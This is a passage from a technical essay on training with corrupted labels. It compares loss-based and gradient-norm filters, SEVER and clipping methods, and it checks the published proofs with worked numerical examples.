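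The rest of the proof is routine. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which any example's Jacobian can stretch a vector, so a full gradient is at most $C$ times as long as the loss-layer gradient. In the worst case, the filter keeps every example with a wrong label. For a batch of 100 with ten wrong labels, the filtered average then differs from the clean average as follows.

| Gradients | Number | Weight of each in the clean average | Weight of each in the filtered average | Total change in weight | Greatest length |
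|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, kept | 80 | 1/100 | 1/90 | 0.089 | $Ck$ |
| Clean, dropped by mistake | 10 | 1/100 | 0 | 0.100 | $Ck$ |
| Clean, lost to corruption | 10 | 1/100 | 0 | 0.100 | $Ck$ |
| Corrupted, kept | 10 | 0 | 1/90 | 0.111 | $Cv$ |

The third row holds the gradients that the ten mislabeled examples would have had with their right labels. Multiplying each change in weight by the greatest length and adding up the rows limits the error to $0.289\,Ck+0.111\,Cv$. The same count for any corruption rate below one half gives Lemma 1 of Liu and colleagues:

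$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{filtered}}\|\ \le\ Ck\,\frac{3\varepsilon-4\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon}+Cv\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This holds for any rule that drops a share ε of the batch, including a random one. But without a filter on the norm, an adversary in a regression task can make $v$ arbitrarily large by choosing extreme targets. With $v=k$, the right-hand side becomes $4\varepsilon Ck$. By the biased-gradient theorem, training then reaches a point where the clean gradient has a norm of that order.

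The same argument works for PRL(G). If $L$ is the length of the longest clean gradient, every surviving corrupted gradient has length at most $L$, and the error is at most $4\varepsilon L$. The printed proof of this result, Corollary 1, contains an algebra mistake. It correctly derives $2L-2(1-\varepsilon)xL/n$, where $x$ is the number of clean examples kept and $n$ is the total number kept. It then substitutes $x=(1-2\varepsilon)m$ and $n=(1-\varepsilon)m$ incorrectly and gets $4L-2L\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The proof describes this expression as being of order $\varepsilon L$, but it approaches $4L$ as the corruption rate goes to zero. The correct substitution gives $2L-2(1-2\varepsilon)L=4\varepsilon L$, so the corollary still holds.

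At corruption rates of 25% or more, the guaranteed error bound of $4\varepsilon Ck$ is no better than the bound of $Ck$ for a learner that ignores the data and always uses a gradient of zero. Liu and colleagues report useful results at 45% and 70% corruption, but that corruption is far from the worst case.

The argument also requires the filter to drop at least as many examples as there are wrong labels in the batch. If a batch of 128 has 30 wrong labels and the filter drops 26 examples, four wrong labels can survive even when every dropped example is mislabeled, and nothing then limits their gradient norms. In regression, one of them could ruin the step. In classification with cross-entropy, the danger is smaller because the loss-layer norm never exceeds $\sqrt2$. Liu and colleagues recommend overestimating ε, and dropping a larger fraction than the true corruption rate helped in nearly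 all of their tests.

They summarise the two guarantees as errors of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for PRL(G) and $\varepsilon\sqrt q$ for PRL(L), where $d$ is the number of parameters and $q$ the number of outputs. A vector of $d$ numbers of ordinary size has a length of about $\sqrt d$, and a network has far more parameters than outputs. However, this comparison favours PRL(L) too much because it omits the constant $C$, which can also grow with the number of parameters.

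### Why length reveals little in high dimensions

Any method that judges points by their length runs into the factor $\sqrt d$, so a better proof would not remove it. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain why in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. Suppose the clean gradients have $d$ entries, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length is a sum of $d$ terms that average 1, so a typical length is $\sqrt d$. For $d=10{,}000$ that is 100, and nearly all clean gradients have lengths between 98 and 102. Their directions are scattered, so they almost cancel in a large average.

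Suppose an adversary replaces 10% of the gradients with vectors of length 100 that all point the same way. Together they shift the average by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d=0.1\times100=10$. A filter that drops the longest 10% of gradients has a cutoff of about 100.9, so it drops only clean gradients and keeps every corrupted one. Filtering by distance from the average instead of length would not fix this. Taking the median of each entry separately would not fix it either, because small errors in 10,000 entries can also add up to a length of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

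An adversary who controls only the labels has less freedom. In a model with one output, an example's gradient is a number times a fixed vector, and a wrong label changes only the number. Liu and colleagues conclude that label corruption is unlikely to change the direction of the gradients systematically. This is partly right. If the fixed vectors are as scattered as the Gaussian ones above, their components along a direction chosen in advance have an average size of 0.8. If the numbers are capped at 1, an adversary who corrupts a random tenth of the examples so that they all push in that direction adds a shift of about 0.08. Choosing the tenth with the largest components in that direction raises the shift to about 0.2, which is still far below 10.

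In a real network, however, the gradients of different examples share directions. Each logit usually has a bias, a parameter added directly to it, so the logit's derivative with respect to the bias is 1 for every example. If 20% of the cats are labeled "dog", all of these examples push the dog bias up and the cat bias down. The gradients from systematic errors can therefore point in similar directions even when the adversary changes only the labels.

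### SEVER and the search for a shared direction

Corrupted gradients of ordinary length shift the average only if they point the same way, which makes them detectable by their variance in that direction. Suppose a share ε of the gradients shifts the average by $\delta$ in some direction. Their components in that direction must then average $\delta/\varepsilon$, which adds at least $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2=\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance there. In the Gaussian example, the variance is about 900 along the adversary's direction and 1 in every other direction. Scattered corrupted gradients can't be detected this way, but they largely cancel, so the learner doesn't need to find them.

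Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, build a filter on this principle. SEVER works with any training method:

1. Train on the current dataset until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute the full gradient of every example and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows.
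4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Stop if the scores add up to no more than clean data would produce. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the largest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1.

The random cutoff makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. If the corrupted examples account for most of the total score, the filter removes more corrupted examples than clean ones on average. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler rule that runs for a few rounds and removes a fixed share of the examples in each, starting with the highest scores.

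Filtering may need more than one round. In tests on a spam filter, some planted examples agreed with the first model's predictions, so their gradients were zero and no gradient-based score could flag them. After SEVER removed the other planted examples and retrained, the model no longer fitted the remaining ones, and their scores rose sharply. PRL(G) and PRL(L) recompute their scores at every step, so they can also detect an example that becomes harmful only later.

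Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with filters that used the loss, the gradient norm and the distance from the average gradient. They designed an attack on regression data that evaded all of these filters, because the planted examples had scores well within the normal range. The attack fabricated inputs as well as responses, so it doesn't prove that label corruption alone could evade them.

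SEVER guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that the clean gradient at the final parameters has length at most of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the clean gradients in every direction and at every setting of the parameters. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, and the adversary may corrupt inputs as well as labels.

The rate $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is the best possible when the learner knows only the variance. Suppose a quantity equals $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and zero otherwise. Its variance is just under $\sigma^2$ and its mean is $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. An adversary who replaces the rare large values with zeros leaves only zeros, and no method can recover the mean from them.

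Liu and colleagues present the change from $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ as an improvement when only labels are corrupted. At 1% corruption, $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but their proof requires a limit $L$ on the length of every clean gradient, which rules out rare huge values, while SEVER's limits only the variance in each direction. Ignoring SEVER's unspecified constant, its bound in the Gaussian example with 10,000 parameters and 10% corruption is $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 0.3, while PRL(G)'s is $4\varepsilon L$, or about 40. PRL(G)'s bound is smaller only if no clean gradient is longer than $\sigma/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)$. At 1% corruption this is $2.5\sigma$, which gradients with many independent entries would far exceed.

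SEVER has serious practical difficulties, however. Its matrix has one row per example and one column per parameter. Liu and colleagues had 60,000 examples and a network with millions of parameters. Even with only one million parameters, at four bytes per number, the matrix would take up 240 gigabytes. The theory also assumes a lot of data. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that their conditions hold when the number of examples is at least of order $d/\varepsilon$, up to further factors, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of corrupted examples. For a million parameters and 10% corruption, that is about ten million examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.

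Another weakness of SEVER is that it assumes clean gradients don't vary much more in some directions than in others. This is less likely to hold in classification, because examples of different classes pull the model in different directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues got better results when they centered and filtered the gradients of each class separately. They also note that in practice data often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest. SEVER may then find a direction in which clean examples differ, and remove unusual but correct ones.

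### Clipping instead of dropping

Instead of dropping long gradients, a learner can clip them, scaling any gradient longer than a threshold $\kappa$ down to length $\kappa$. If the greatest length $L$ of a clean gradient is known, setting $\kappa = L$ leaves the clean gradients unchanged. Each corrupted gradient, once clipped, differs from the clean gradient it replaced by at most $2L$, so the average is off by at most $2\varepsilon L$. This worst-case bound is half that of PRL(G), because clipping never discards a clean example.

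Worst-case performance is a poor predictor of typical performance. When the corrupted gradients are the longest, dropping removes them completely, while clipping shortens each to length $\kappa$ and leaves it in the update. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on predicting the positions of facial features, scored by R² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average). With 40% of the targets generated by a false linear rule, dropping by full gradient norm reached 0.86, while clipping each example's gradient gave −1.60. False targets that follow a common rule are likely to produce gradients that add up instead of cancelling.

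Deep learning normally uses an even cruder method, clipping the average gradient of the whole batch to guard against unstable training. This shortens the contributions of clean and corrupted examples alike. In the same test, it scored −32.8, about as badly as training with no protection.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, analysed why clipping fails even in a simple case, a two-class linear classifier trained on one example at a time. Clipping is then equivalent to using a loss that grows linearly once an example is fitted badly enough, much like the Huber loss in regression. Because the slope never falls back towards zero, a wrong label keeps its full influence however confidently the model contradicts it. The paper proves that, for some data that a line separates perfectly, adding random label flips makes the best linear classifier under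 this loss no better than guessing. The data in the proof are specially constructed, and Menon and colleagues expect real datasets and nonlinear models to suffer less.

Their remedy is to clip a different part of the gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_c$ with respect to the labeled class's probability $p_c$ has size $1/p_c$. Capping this factor at $\kappa$ changes the loss-layer gradient from $p-y$ to

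$$\min(1,\ \kappa p_c)\,(p-y).$$

Examples with $p_c$ above $1/\kappa$ train as usual. For examples below that threshold, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $p_c$ and vanishes as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. The cat photograph from the first section gave loss-layer gradient norms of 0.42, 1.01 and 1.15 for the labels "cat", "dog" and "horse". With $\kappa=2$ these become 0.42, 0.49 and 0.21, so the least plausible label now produces the smallest gradient.

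Although this method is called gradient clipping, it acts as a soft filter on the loss. The factor $1/p_c$ is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the cap takes effect exactly when the loss exceeds $\log\kappa$. Above that threshold, the method gradually reduces an example's weight as its loss grows, whereas the trimmed loss would drop the example entirely.

On CIFAR-10 with a 40% chance of random corruption for each label, Menon and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 61.4% for ordinary cross-entropy, 56.7% with standard clipping and 83.6% with their version. However, their version also reduces the influence of hard but correctly labelled examples. At the start of training on 100 classes, every label has a probability of about 1%, so with $\kappa=10$ every example's gradient is a tenth of its usual size. With the cap at its lowest useful value, 1, the loss becomes the linear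 function $1-p_c$. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a network trained on clean labels reached only 12.1% accuracy with a linear loss, compared with 66.6% with cross-entropy.

Their guarantee covers only symmetric corruption, and it limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2022) introduces a related method, *LogitClip*, which caps the length of the logit vector instead and so keeps the predicted probabilities away from zero. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent corruption, LogitClip raised accuracy from 68.4% to 86.6%.

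A threshold that suits the start of training may be wrong later, because the gradients shrink as the model fits the data. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, therefore choose a new $\kappa$ at every step. They fit two Gaussian curves to the current cross-entropy losses and treat the curve with the lower mean as the clean examples and the other as the wrong labels. From these curves they estimate the ratio of the average clipped factor for wrong labels to the average for clean ones. The ratio is 1 at $\kappa=1$, because every factor is then 1, and it rises with the threshold. They search for the threshold at which the ratio meets a preset limit.

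On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed threshold and with a simple schedule that lowers the threshold towards 1 during training. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

| Corruption | Fixed threshold | Falling threshold | Threshold from fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 50% | 84.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 34.2 | 21.3 | 43.8 |
| Asymmetric | 59.0 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
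| Instance-dependent | 44.2 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Human errors | 79.8 | 82.2 | 81.5 |

The fixed threshold does badly under structured corruption. Most of the improvement over it comes from lowering the threshold over time, which the simple schedule also does. The fitted curves matter most at 80% symmetric corruption, where the schedule does worse than no adjustment. Ye and colleagues also reran *LogitClip* under instance-dependent corruption and found almost no benefit (61.2%, against 60.4% for plain cross-entropy), so the gains from clipping evidently depend a lot on the setup.

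Ye and colleagues prove that, under symmetric corruption at rate ε with $K$ classes, the model that minimises the noisy loss has an expected clean loss within

$$\frac{\log\kappa}{1-\varepsilon K/(K-1)}$$

of the best possible. For ten classes, 50% corruption and $\kappa=10$, this comes to 5.2. The clipped loss itself can't exceed $1+\log\kappa$, or 3.3, so the guarantee is empty in that case. At $\kappa=2$ it is 1.56 against a maximum loss of 1.69, which is hardly better. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the method than the theorem is.

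The fitted curves depend on the small-loss assumption, since the rule treats the group with lower losses as clean. If an adversary or a systematic confusion gives wrong labels small losses, the rule will base its threshold on the wrong group. Even with the right threshold, a wrong label with a high $p_c$ still has its full effect on training.

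## Why a small loss can come with a large gradient, and the reverse

A loss filter and a gradient filter keep different examples only when their scores rank a batch differently. This can happen because an example's full gradient, given in the first section as $\nabla_\theta\,\ell=J^{\top}(p-y)$, is its output error multiplied by its sensitivity, while the loss depends on the output error alone. Two examples with the same loss can have gradients of very different lengths if the model is more sensitive at one input than at the other. A smaller difference arises because the loss and the length of the output error are different functions of the same prediction.

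### Three examples in a linear regression

In linear regression with one target, the model predicts $\hat y=w\cdot x$. The output error is the residual $r=\hat y-y$, and the Jacobian is simply the input $x$. The three scores are therefore

$$\text{loss}=\tfrac12 r^2,\qquad \text{loss-layer norm}=|r|,\qquad \text{full norm}=|r|\,\|x\|.$$

The first two give the same ranking, as the previous section noted. The full norm can disagree with both, as three invented examples show.

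| Example | $\lvert r\rvert$ | $\lVert x\rVert$ | Loss | Full gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted, influential input | 0.5 | 10 | 0.125 | 5 |
| Corrupted, weak input | 3 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose each filter can drop one example. The loss filter drops the third, which hardly affects the model, and keeps the second, whose gradient is more than twice as long as the clean example's. PRL(G) drops the second and keeps the third. Each filter removes one of the two wrong targets, so they detect corruption equally well, but the remaining wrong target has a gradient of length 5 with the loss filter and 0.3 with PRL(G).

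### Leverage

A wrong target can leave a small residual, as in the second example, when the example is influential enough to pull the fit towards itself. Take five clean examples whose inputs are 1 or −1 and whose targets equal their inputs, so that the true slope is 1. A sixth example has the input 10, and corruption has changed its target from 10 to 0. Least squares without an intercept gives a slope of $5/105$, or about 0.05. Each clean example has a residual of 0.95 and a loss of 0.45, while the wrong one has a residual of 0.48 and a loss of 0.11.

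A loss filter that drops one example removes a clean one. Refitting on the remaining five lowers the slope to 0.04, and the wrong example still has the smallest loss, so the filter keeps it again. In the original fit to all six examples, the full gradient norm is 0.95 for each clean example and 4.76 for the wrong one, so PRL(G) drops the wrong example and the next fit recovers the slope exactly. The wrong example has a large norm because the gradients at a least-squares solution add up to zero, so its gradient must be as large as the sum of the five clean ones.

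Statisticians call an input far from the others a leverage point. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the inputs, the leverage of example $i$ is

$$h_i=x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i,$$

which is the amount by which the prediction at $x_i$ moves when its own target moves by one unit. The sixth example has a leverage of 0.95, so the fit follows its target almost completely. The guarantee of Bhatia and colleagues for loss filtering excludes datasets like this one through its condition on the eigenvalues.

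The failure comes from starting at the least-squares fit and alternating between selecting and refitting, not from the trimmed loss itself. Least trimmed squares, a standard estimator in robust statistics, seeks the subset of a given size that some model fits with the smallest total squared residual. Here that subset is the five clean examples, which a slope of 1 fits perfectly. Software for least trimmed squares usually starts the search from many small random subsets, some of which are likely to be clean. With a large neural network, so many restarts would take a lot of compute.

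PRL(G) has the opposite weakness. It can drop a leverage point with a correct target, because such a point also tends to have a long gradient. Suppose the sixth target is correct and all six examples have residuals of 0.5 from measurement noise. The full gradient norm is then 5 for the sixth example and 0.5 for the others, so PRL(G) drops the sixth, which is the most informative example in the dataset. The variance of the estimated slope is proportional to $1/\sum_i x_i^2$, so dropping that example raises the variance from $1/105$ to $1/5$ of the noise variance, a factor of 21.

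Generalised M-estimators try to limit the harm from leverage points without discarding the good ones. They solve a weighted version of the least-squares equations,

$$\sum_i \omega(x_i,r_i)\,r_i\,x_i=0,$$

in which the weight $\omega$ depends on the input as well as the residual. In the Mallows type, an extreme input lowers the weight even if the model fits the target well. In the Schweppe type, the weight falls only if the residual is also too large for that input. Clipping each example's full gradient to length $\kappa$, as in the previous section, gives the weight $\min(1,\ \kappa/(|r_i|\,\|x_i\|))$ and is therefore a Schweppe-type estimator. It leaves a leverage point at full weight as long as its residual is small enough.

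Covariate filtering removes examples with extreme inputs before fitting a model. This makes sense when an adversary may have altered the inputs. When only the labels can be corrupted, an extreme input isn't evidence that its label is wrong, although a wrong label on such an input would do more harm.

Multiplying the output error by the sensitivity can make a score worse at detecting wrong labels. If labels go wrong at random, sensitivity has the same distribution among right and wrong labels, so it only adds noise to the ranking. Suppose the logarithm of the output error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean that is 1 higher for wrong labels. Ranking by the error alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. If the logarithm of the sensitivity is also normal and varies independently with the same standard deviation, ranking by the gradient norm gives only 0.69.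 The calculation no longer applies if an adversary corrupts the most influential inputs, because sensitivity is then related to whether a label is wrong.

### Sensitivity in a deep network

Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, derived the same product for networks with many layers. They wanted to speed up training on clean data by picking examples with long gradients more often, which is the reverse of filtering, but needs the same score. In a fully connected network, the gradient for the weights of layer $l$ is the outer product of the activations $a_{l-1}$ entering the layer and the error signal that comes back to it from the output. Its length satisfies

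$$\|\nabla_{W_l}\ell\|\ \le\ \|a_{l-1}\|\,\|\Delta_l\|\,\|p-y\|,$$

where $\Delta_l$ collects the weights and slopes through which the error signal travels back. The length of the input in linear regression thus has two counterparts, the size of the activations and the amplification of the error.

Katharopoulos and Fleuret argue that careful initialisation and normalisation layers make both factors similar across examples. If so, $\|p-y\|$ alone gives nearly the same ranking as the full gradient norm. This is an empirical assumption, since it is mathematically possible for one image to produce much larger activations than another.

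Two further effects can make the full norm differ from a product of lengths. In a model with several outputs, the Jacobian may stretch errors more in some directions than in others, so two wrong labels for the same photograph can produce output errors of equal length but different full norms. Transformers and convolutional networks also apply the same weights at many positions in the input. Li and colleagues write the gradient for these weights as a sum $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^{\top}$ over positions $t$, where $\delta_t$ is the backpropagated error signal and $a_t$ is the activation. Contributions from different positions can reinforce each other or cancel.

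### Saturation

Low sensitivity is one reason why a large loss can come with a small gradient. Another is a loss function that levels off. The Welsch loss, which robust statisticians use for regression, is

$$\frac{c^2}{2}\left(1-e^{-r^2/c^2}\right),\qquad\text{with derivative}\qquad r\,e^{-r^2/c^2}.$$

The Welsch loss, $\frac{c^2}{2}\left(1-e^{-(r/c)^2}\right)$, behaves like the squared loss for small residuals $r$ and approaches a ceiling for large ones. With $c=2$, residuals of 1, 2 and 5 have losses of 0.44, 1.26 and 2.00, and derivatives of 0.78, 0.74 and 0.01. A filter that removes examples with large gradients would drop the moderate residuals and keep the extreme ones. The extreme examples would do almost no harm in that step because their gradients are close to zero.

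In classification, the linear loss $1-p_c$ from the previous section behaves the same way. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $p_c(p-y)$, which with two classes has norm $\sqrt2\,p_c(1-p_c)$. The norm is 0.35 for an example the model is undecided about ($p_c=0.5$) and 0.014 for a label it almost rules out ($p_c=0.01$). A filter that drops examples with large norms would remove the undecided ones, which may be correct and useful. The labels the model almost rules out already have little effect on it, because the loss is nearly flat there.

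Cross-entropy does not level off as $p_c$ approaches zero. The softmax flattens, but the logarithm steepens just enough to compensate, so the gradient with respect to the logits remains $p-y$. When the model confidently predicts a class other than the label, the loss-layer gradient norm is therefore at least 1.

Units inside the network can still saturate. In *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017) compared the loss with the exact full gradient norm for the first 20,000 examples seen in training. In a recurrent network that predicted the next word, some examples had a high loss and a very low gradient norm. They attributed this to the network's tanh units, whose slope is close to zero when their input is far from zero, so little of the error signal passes back. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the formula, since a nearly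 flat unit makes $\Delta_l$ small.

### How far apart cross-entropy can pull the rankings

With cross-entropy, unlike the squared loss, the loss and the loss-layer norm can rank examples differently. The loss depends only on the probability $p_c$ of the labeled class, while the norm also depends on how the model distributes the remaining $1-p_c$ over the other classes:

$$\|p-y\|^2=(1-p_c)^2+\sum_{k\ne c}p_k^2 .$$

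The last sum is smallest when the other classes share the remainder equally, and largest when one of them gets all of it. For $q$ classes this gives

$$(1-p_c)\sqrt{\frac{q}{q-1}}\ \le\ \|p-y\|\ \le\ (1-p_c)\sqrt2 .$$

With two classes, the bounds coincide and the norm is $\sqrt2(1-p_c)$. This rises whenever the loss does, so the loss filter and PRL(L) drop the same examples. With ten classes, the bounds differ by a factor of 1.34, and the loss and the norm can rank two examples in opposite orders only if their values of $1-p_c$ are within that factor of each other. As the number of classes grows, the factor approaches $\sqrt2$, about 1.41.

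This exception covers the examples that matter most for filtering. If two labels both have probabilities below 25%, their values of $1-p_c$ lie between 0.75 and 1, and either can have the larger gradient norm. Three possible predictions for ten classes show the difference.

| Prediction | Loss | Loss-layer norm |
|---|---|---|
| Label 20%, one other class 80% | 1.61 | 1.13 |
| Label 1%, nine other classes 11% each | 4.61 | 1.04 |
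| Label 1%, one other class 99% | 4.61 | 1.40 |

The loss filter would drop the second and third examples first, and it would rank them equally because their losses are the same. PRL(L) would drop the third and then the first, because in both the model assigns a high probability to one particular class other than the label. It would drop the second last, because there the model assigns a low probability to the label but no high probability to any other class.

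Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage of PRL(L) and illustrate it with two predictions over ten classes. Prediction A gives the label a probability of 0.28 and every other class 0.08. Prediction B gives the label 0.30, one rival 0.34, and the other eight classes between 0 and 0.10. A has the higher loss (1.273, against 1.204 for B), so the loss filter would drop A first. B has the larger loss-layer norm (0.795, against 0.759 for A), so PRL(L) would drop B first. They argue that B is more likely to be mislabeled, because a second class has a high probability.

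They also give a condition for such reversals. Let $V$ be the variance of the probabilities of the $q-1$ classes other than the label. Rewriting the sum of squares in terms of $V$ gives

$$\|p-y\|^2=\frac{q}{q-1}(1-p_c)^2+(q-1)V .$$

So if B has the larger label probability, and hence the smaller loss, its norm is at least as large as A's exactly when

$$V_B-V_A\ \ge\ \frac{q}{(q-1)^2}\,(p_c^B-p_c^A)(2-p_c^B-p_c^A).$$

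Liu and colleagues present this as a sufficient condition, but the derivation shows that it is also necessary. In their example, the left side is 0.0098 and the right side is 0.0035.

Their argument that B is more suspicious is reasonable for that pair, because the model gives the label the highest probability by a wide margin in A and only the second highest in B. But a high probability for another class can also mean that the photograph is ambiguous. Suppose the model assigns a correctly labeled truck 0.45 for "truck" and 0.55 for "automobile", and assigns a mislabeled image 0.30 for its label, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. The losses are 0.80 and 1.20, so the loss filter drops the mislabeled image. The gradient norms are 0.78 and 0.74, so PRL(L) drops the truck. Which ranking is better depends on whether wrong labels or ambiguous images more often cause the model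 to give another class a high probability.

The ceiling on the output error also affects PRL(G). With ten classes, any example whose label has a predicted probability below 25% has a loss-layer norm between 0.79 and 1.41. If one such example is more than 1.8 times as sensitive as another in the direction of its error, its full gradient is larger, whatever the two predictions are. PRL(G) may therefore rank examples with doubtful labels mainly by sensitivity.

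An example whose label the model already assigns a high probability must be much more sensitive to produce a large full gradient. With a loss of 0.05, $p_c$ is 0.95 and the loss-layer norm is at most 0.07, so the example would have to be at least 14 times as sensitive as one with a loss-layer norm of 1 to match its full gradient. Classification differs here from regression, where differences in input size can easily make up such a factor.

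### One guarantee for both filters

These bounds show that the theorem behind PRL(L) also covers loss filtering. The previous section limited the error in the average gradient through $k$, the largest loss-layer norm of a clean example, and $v$, the largest norm of a wrong label that remains. Under PRL(L), $v$ is at most $k$. Now suppose a loss filter drops at least as many examples as there are wrong labels. If a wrong label survives, the filter must have dropped a clean example with at least as large a loss, and therefore at least as large a value of $1-p_c$. Applying the upper bound to the wrong label and the lower bound to the clean one gives

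$$v\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2(q-1)}{q}}\;k ,$$

which is less than $\sqrt2\,k$ for any number of classes. For ten classes and 10% corruption, the limit on the gradient error rises from $0.40\,Ck$ under PRL(L) to $0.44\,Ck$ under a loss filter, where $C$ is the largest stretch of any example's Jacobian. With the squared loss the two limits are equal. Liu and colleagues fault loss filters for lacking a guarantee against agnostic corruption, but their own lemma supplies one of almost the same strength. If PRL(L) trains better classifiers, the reason has to lie outside this theorem.

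The same comparison reverses their ranking of the two gradient filters. The length $L$ of the longest clean gradient is at most $Ck$, so PRL(G)'s limit of $4\varepsilon L$ is always at least as tight as PRL(L)'s limit of $4\varepsilon Ck$. In the three-example regression, $L$ is 2 and $Ck$ is 20.

### The quadratic counterexample

To show that loss and gradient norm can disagree even for a squared loss, Liu and colleagues use the function

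$$\varphi(x_1,x_2)=0.5\,x_1^2+50\,x_2^2 .$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for parameters. At $(1000,\,1)$ the function equals 500,050 and its gradient, $(1000,\,100)$, has length 1,005. At $(495,\,-49.5)$ the function is only 245,025, but the gradient has length 4,975. The arithmetic is right, but the example compares one function at two settings of the parameters, whereas a filter compares the losses of many training examples at a single setting.

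The example carries over to filtering if the losses of all the training examples have the same shape and differ only in where their minimum lies. This happens when a model's two parameters are themselves its predictions and an error in the second counts 100 times as much as an error in the first. In ordinary linear regression, the losses also differ in shape, because the loss of training example $i$ has a curvature of $\|x_i\|^2$ in the direction of its input and none at right angles to it. The three-example table is therefore a better counterexample, because it uses one setting of the parameters and requires only inputs of different lengths.

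Liu and colleagues add that, for a quadratic function, loss and gradient norm rise together if the condition number is below $3+2\sqrt2$, or about 5.83. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. They cite Nocedal, Sartenaer and Zhu (2002), in *On the Behavior of the Gradient Norm in the Steepest Descent Method*, but the theorem there is about something else. It concerns steepest descent, in which each step follows the negative gradient to the lowest point along that line. For a condition number $\gamma$, Nocedal and colleagues prove that the gradients at two successive steps satisfy

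$$\frac{\|g_{t+1}\|^2}{\|g_t\|^2}\ \le\ \frac{(\gamma-1)^2}{4\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side exceeds 1 only if $\gamma>3+2\sqrt2$. Below that threshold, the gradient norm cannot rise from one step to the next. The theorem does not apply to arbitrary pairs of points.

The two points in the counterexample are successive iterates of this method. From $(1000,\,1)$, the best step length is 0.505, which leads exactly to $(495,\,-49.5)$. The squared gradient norm grows by a factor of 24.5, the largest growth the theorem allows for $\gamma=100$.

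For arbitrary points, a much smaller condition number is enough to reverse the order. The function $0.5\,x_1^2+x_2^2$ has curvatures of 1 and 2. Its value is 1.125 at $(1.5,\,0)$, where the gradient norm is 1.5, and 0.81 at $(0,\,0.9)$, where the norm is 1.8. Nocedal and colleagues plot a function with a condition number of 5, again below the threshold, and mark two points where it has the same value but the gradient norms are 2 and 4.47. The two orders always agree only if the curvature is the same in every direction. The mistake does not undermine the main point of Liu and colleagues, since agreement requires even stronger assumptions than they thought.

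The gradient norm can be a very unreliable guide to the loss. Nocedal and colleagues began studying it after they ran two optimisation methods on the same test function until neither could make further progress. One method reached a slightly lower value than the other, although its squared gradient norm was about 500 million times as large. The condition number at the solution was around $10^{13}$.

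### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Liu and colleagues connect the two scores through the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. A function $\varphi$ with lowest value $\varphi^*$ satisfies it if there is a constant $s>0$ such that, for all parameters $\theta$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\varphi(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ s\,\big(\varphi(\theta)-\varphi^*\big).$$

A function of this kind can't be nearly flat while it is far above its minimum. Liu and colleagues apply the inequality to each example's loss and take $\varphi^*$ to be zero for every example, because a large network can fit every training label. Sorting examples by loss therefore sorts them by a lower bound on their gradient norms.

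The inequality sets a lower bound on the gradient norm for a given loss but no upper bound, so an example with a small loss can still have a large gradient. In linear regression it holds for each example as an equation, with $s=\|x\|^2$, but the largest constant that works for all examples is the smallest of these values, which is 0.01 in the three-example table. With that constant, the inequality guarantees a gradient norm of at least 0.3 for the corrupted example at the weak input, which is its exact norm. For the corrupted example at the influential input, it guarantees only 0.05, although the actual norm is 5.

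An upper bound needs a limit on the curvature. If the curvature never exceeds $M$, then $\|\nabla\varphi\|^2\le 2M(\varphi-\varphi^*)$. Given both bounds, a larger loss guarantees a longer gradient only if it is more than $M/s$ times the other example's loss. In the table, $M$ is 100, so $M/s$ is 10,000. When all the inputs have the same length, $M$ equals $s$ and the rankings by loss and by gradient norm agree exactly.

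For cross-entropy, the lower bound itself fails. With two classes, half the squared loss-layer norm is $(1-p_c)^2$, and the loss is $-\log p_c$. Half the squared norm is about 1% of the loss at $p_c=0.99$ and about 0.1% at $p_c=0.999$, so no positive $s$ works for all predictions. The bound also fails as $p_c$ approaches 0, because the loss grows without limit and the norm does not. Multiplying by a Jacobian of bounded size cannot fix this. Yet loss and loss-layer norm rank examples identically in the two-class case, so the rankings can agree even when the inequality fails.

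### Measured agreement

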